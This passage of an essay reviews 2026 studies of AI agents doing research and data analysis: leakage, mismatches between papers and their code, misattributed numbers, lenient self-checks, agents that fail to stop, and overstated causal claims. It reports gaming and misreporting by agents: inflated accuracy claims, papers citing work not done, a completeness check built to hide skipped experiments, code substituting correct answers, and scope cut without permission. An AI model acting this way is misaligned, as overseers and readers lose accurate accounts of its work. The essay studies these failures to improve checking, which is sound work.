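Clear instructions can prevent some of these errors. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built forecasting models and stated how well they expected the models to perform. Neighbouring time periods in the data overlapped, so agents that held out periods at random were testing on near copies of their training data. In 26 of the 28 runs where agents did this, they claimed a score more than 0.2 too high. When the prompt required a gap between the training and test periods, no claim was more than 0.05 too high. Several of the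 stronger agents noticed the overlap without being told. A person could protect a causal project in a similar way by fixing the control variables, and when to measure them, before the agent sees any results. Netflix's oci-agent workflow already requires this.

Leakage was a problem before agents. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had listed leakage errors affecting 648 papers in 30 fields.

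*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes perturbing the data to see whether an agent can still tell signal from noise. These checks can expose an agent that finds patterns in noise, but they don't test whether its causal graph is correct. If someone shuffled the hospital stays among the patients, the steroid effect would disappear, as it should, and the agent would pass while still adjusting for the wrong variable.

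### Papers that don't match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested AI agents on whole research projects. Ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. All the experiments could run on a computer. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

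The most common integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68). Only two papers presented hard-coded numbers as computed results. A paper failed if it failed any one item, which is a strict but reasonable rule for integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none.

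Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments and left four of them off its schedule. It then built its completeness check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 complete. The steroid agent made a similar mistake when it used its own graph to analyze the trial.

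The judge in this benchmark was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the most successful agent tested. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company. The second model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the figure of 114 depends partly on the judge.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. These misattributed numbers are less alarming than invented ones but harder to detect, because a simple search for each number in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of them. In the steroid project, the trial's files could contain both the unadjusted effect of 0 and the adjusted effect of −0.5, so a paper that reported −0.5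 as the unadjusted effect would pass such a search.

A stricter program, which also compares the text around a number with its possible sources, did better. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the others were traceable too, so an uncertified number is worth checking but is not evidence of misconduct.

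Agents also tend to carry on when they should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents analyses with several stages, and in some cases the right decision is not to proceed. Experts who read the final reports judged that agents handled 50% of these cases correctly, compared with 75% of the cases where they should have proceeded. Judged by the execution records, agents handled only 17% of the "stop" cases correctly, because a report can leave out an invalid analysis that the agent ran. The benchmark did not test causal identification, but agents should also stop when an effect is unidentifiable, and the models in CausalDS often failed to do so.

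### What checking by running code can find

The most favourable evidence comes from a study that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Most of the studies trained or probed small open language models, so this too is evidence about research in general.

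In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before the relevant study came out, making 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents were willing to publish negative results. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files and confirmed every claim they tested.

Checks that involved the code worked much better than reading the text alone. The agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found that each had a serious mismatch between what the code did and what the submission claimed. One of the programs replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the accuracy reported in that submission fell from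 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

AI referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. When a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, the major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. An agent's written criticism is therefore worth testing but is weak evidence by itself.

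Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that research by AI agents was more rigorous than human research. This finding came from two Gemini models' ratings of 202 papers by the agents and 202 by humans. The agents' advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones, so the advantage is probably due more to the procedure than to the agents.

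The agents were much weaker at interpretation. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, they treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. This matters for causal claims because a non-significant result can be compatible with both no effect and a large one, as when a drug's estimated effect is 2 days with an interval from −1 to 5.

Rerunning the code would not have exposed the steroid error either, because the code does what the paper describes and gives −0.5 every time. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to examine the study design and ask when the laboratory measured the white-cell count.

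Language models can answer some questions of this kind. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models received two versions of a machine-learning experiment, the published design and a copy with a planted flaw, and had to identify the original. Each pair was presented in both orders. The best two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were right both times for 78% to 79% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. This ability is useful, but a reviewer normally sees only one version of an experiment.

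### Agents that stop too soon

An agent can also notice a problem and leave it unsolved. In 34 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues read, the agent knew it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it reduced the work without permission by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or narrowing the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse than the baseline when fitted to all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three materials used to test whether it carried over, but still wrote the paper.

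Scientists often have good reasons to narrow a project, and admitting a shortfall is honest, but in causal work an abandoned search can look like a negative finding. If an agent reports that it found no instrument, confounder or effect, the reader needs the logs to know how thoroughly it searched.

The length of a run is a poor guide to how many of the conditions a paper meets. Among papers by the same agent, Lee and colleagues found no clear link between the two. Among different agents on the same project, those that took longer tended to do worse, largely because the slowest agents were also among the weakest.

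### Causal language in the write-up

The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* describes research from October 2026, led by Calvin Isch and Timothy Dörr, on causal claims in cross-sectional social science studies. Such studies measure everything at one time, which makes it hard to establish what caused what. The researchers used language models to analyze almost 200,000 articles and found causal language in 46% of those they reviewed. The problem had grown substantially over two decades.

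Language models also summarized the research, and with some prompts their summaries overstated causation less often than the original abstracts did. But when the prompt asked for a simpler version or for practical implications, the models often made a correlation sound more causal than the evidence allowed. Such requests are common because press officers and policy advisers want that kind of summary. The prompt's effect is encouraging in one way, because a scientist can change a prompt much more easily than a model.

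Careful wording has a limit, however. "At the same white-cell count, patients on higher doses left hospital half a day sooner" accurately describes the steroid data. Summarizing this as "steroids shorten hospital stays" adds a causal claim, which a good prompt might prevent. But the agent in the example had a randomized trial to cite, so even a cautious editor would probably have kept the causal wording. Once published, the claim could enter the training text of later language models, which might then draw a causal arrow from steroids to shorter stays for the next scientist who asks.
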